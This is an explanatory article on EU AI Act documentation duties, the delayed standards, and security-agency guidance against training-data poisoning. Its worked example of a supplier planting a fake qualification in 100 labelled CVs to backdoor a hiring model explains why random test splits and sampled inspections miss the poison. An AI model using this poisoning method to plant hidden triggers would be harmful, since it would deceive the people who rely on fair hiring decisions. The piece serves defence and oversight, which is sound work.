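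As of December 2026, no provider has to follow Articles 10, 11, 12, 15 or 17 yet, and one of these is the only article that mentions data poisoning. Article 4a's access rules for sensitive data already apply, as does general data protection law, which requires companies to secure personal data whether or not they use it for AI.

According to the amendment, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late. Applying the rules without either would have raised costs and led countries to interpret them differently. This is a fair reason, but the delay has a lasting effect on systems released before the new dates, which fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Until then, a company can keep selling new units of the same model.

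If a company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 that it trained on poisoned data, it might never have to document that data. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining the same design on a new dataset would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old they are.

### The missing standards

Words such as "appropriate" are imprecise, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by August 2025, but says they missed that deadline. It describes standards as voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty". Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which following the code of practice does not provide.

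prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft AI Act standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that it turns Article 17 into specific controls that companies can carry out and audit. That should help with written procedures for labelling and storage. The Commission's request for standards also covers data governance and cybersecurity, which matter more for poisoning. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still said the postponement would allow time for the AI Act standards to be published.

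Companies that don't want to wait can use existing international standards. VDE, a German engineering association, points to ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality, ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle, and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. Its own guidance covers data from the first specification to disposal, includes poisoning among the hazards to manage, and makes a data management report the central proof of compliance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also covers data management in its *Quality management system guideline*. Following these standards and guidelines is useful preparation, but it doesn't give a company the legal presumption.

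### What the security agencies advise

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is much more specific than the AI Act. The partners include the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of power or water systems. They present it as best practice rather than a legal duty, though a customer could write parts of it into a contract.

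The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database that records where data came from and its path through the AI system. An organisation should check a dataset as far as possible before accepting it, then sign it on arrival. If staff later make a lasting change to an item, even cropping an image, they should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The agencies also recommend digital signatures that can resist quantum computers.

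For trusted infrastructure, the agencies recommend "zero trust", which means a system keeps checking users and devices even when they are already inside the company's network. They also recommend processing data in secure enclaves, the kind of protected hardware that Atlas uses for its signed records.

The agencies suggest classifying data by sensitivity and the protection it needs, then setting access controls and encryption to match. This works well for protecting secrets but could mislead a company that is worried about poisoning. For example, a copy of Wikipedia contains nothing secret but can do a lot of damage if someone edits it before training. Companies should therefore assess separately how much harm a change to each dataset could cause.

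To deal with poisoned data, the guidance recommends searching for unusual items and filtering the data before every round of training. It also suggests combining several models, since poison may affect only some of them, and adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. However, Souly and colleagues' 250-document result, published months later, suggests that adding clean data may not stop a backdoor.

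The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset or model, attesting that it is free from *known* compromised data. Limiting the certificate to known compromises lets suppliers sign it honestly, but it also lets them sign without ever checking for poisoned data.

The agencies consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering pages crawled from the open web. They advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this advice would stop most small developers from pretraining a language model. For a company that only fine-tunes a model, the practical advice is to ask the model's developer what filtering it did and what evidence it has that the filtering works.

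In May 2026, the G7 cybersecurity agencies published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The list is also voluntary, but it includes a hash of each dataset, which Annex IV doesn't.

### A company that buys 20,000 labelled CVs

Suppose a company buys 20,000 CVs to train a tool that ranks job applicants. The supplier's staff have labelled each CV "suitable" or "unsuitable". The company plans to launch in January 2028, when the rules for recruitment tools will apply.

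The company has to record where the CVs came from and, because they are personal data, why they were originally collected. It has to describe how the supplier's staff chose the labels, how the company cleaned the data, and what it did about bias and gaps. Its technical documentation also has to cover its tests and security measures, including any against poisoning. It doesn't have to record who labelled each CV or when.

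Much of this information belongs to the supplier. Article 25 requires a written agreement with companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system, and the 2026 amendment makes breaches punishable by fines. The article doesn't list datasets, so although a labelling service probably counts, a finished data file might not. The purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to provide records.

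According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess the system and if checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. An inspector could compare the documented description with the files, question the people who signed the test reports, and recheck a sample of labels. If the company had not kept a hash from the day of training, the inspector couldn't be sure that the company had trained on these files.

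Suppose one of the supplier's employees added an invented qualification, the "Norvale certificate", to 100 of the CVs and marked them all suitable. The tool may learn to favour anyone who lists the certificate, and the employee could sell that tip to applicants. The company's documents would all be accurate, since they would name the right supplier and describe the labelling process as the supplier intended it to work.

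The test results would probably look normal too. If the company sets aside a random fifth of the CVs for testing, about 20 of the false ones will be among them. When the tool rates those as suitable, the test will count the ratings as correct. The responsible manager can then in good faith sign a test report in which the model scored higher because it learned the false pattern. Test data from a different source would avoid this.

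An inspector who read 200 of the 20,000 CVs would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one with the certificate:

1 − (1 − 100/20,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

But the inspector would have no particular reason to doubt it, because people disagree about who is suitable and nobody knows every qualification. A search for outliers, which Annex IV gives as an example of data cleaning, could also miss it if the CVs were otherwise ordinary. A program could easily list every qualification that appears only in successful CVs, but somebody would have to think to run it.

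Following the agencies' advice would have helped the company respond to the poisoning but would not have prevented it. A signature made on arrival would have shown that the false labels were already in the delivered file, so investigators could have ruled out the company's own staff. The supplier's certificate would have given the company someone to hold responsible.

If an intruder had instead changed 100 labels after delivery, checking the signature would have revealed the change. But a company that did only what the Act explicitly lists might have no signature to check, although an authority could argue that Article 15 required one.

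### The objection that this is only paperwork

Companies complain about the cost of the high-risk duties, which members of the industry association ACT considered "disproportionate for small companies", according to its *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). The amendment partly addresses this complaint. It will let companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million document their systems on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

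A more serious objection is that complete documentation can still be useless. The company with the Norvale certificate could spend weeks describing its data without anyone checking a single label. People also tend to write as little as they can on forms, as the placeholder text in most AI bills of materials suggests. If staff hours are fixed, a month of writing may even leave less time for checking data.

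Defenders of documentation reply that outsiders can't supervise what nobody has written down. *TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for the Act's technical documentation, cites earlier research on how structured records support audits and regulatory oversight. The law also allows fines for companies that give authorities false or misleading information in reply to a request, so a company takes a risk if it repeats a supplier's claim that three trained people checked every label and hasn't asked for proof. If the Norvale certificate is ever discovered, the company will know from its records which supplier to call and which models to retrain.

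This reply works well for tracing and for honest mistakes, but hardly at all for poison that nobody suspects. How much the duties achieve will depend on what the standards and forms require. If a form requires only a description of how the company cleaned its data, the company can answer with a reassuring paragraph. A form that instead requires the number of labels rechecked, the number found wrong, and the file's hash on the day of training would take less time to fill in and would give an inspector something to test.
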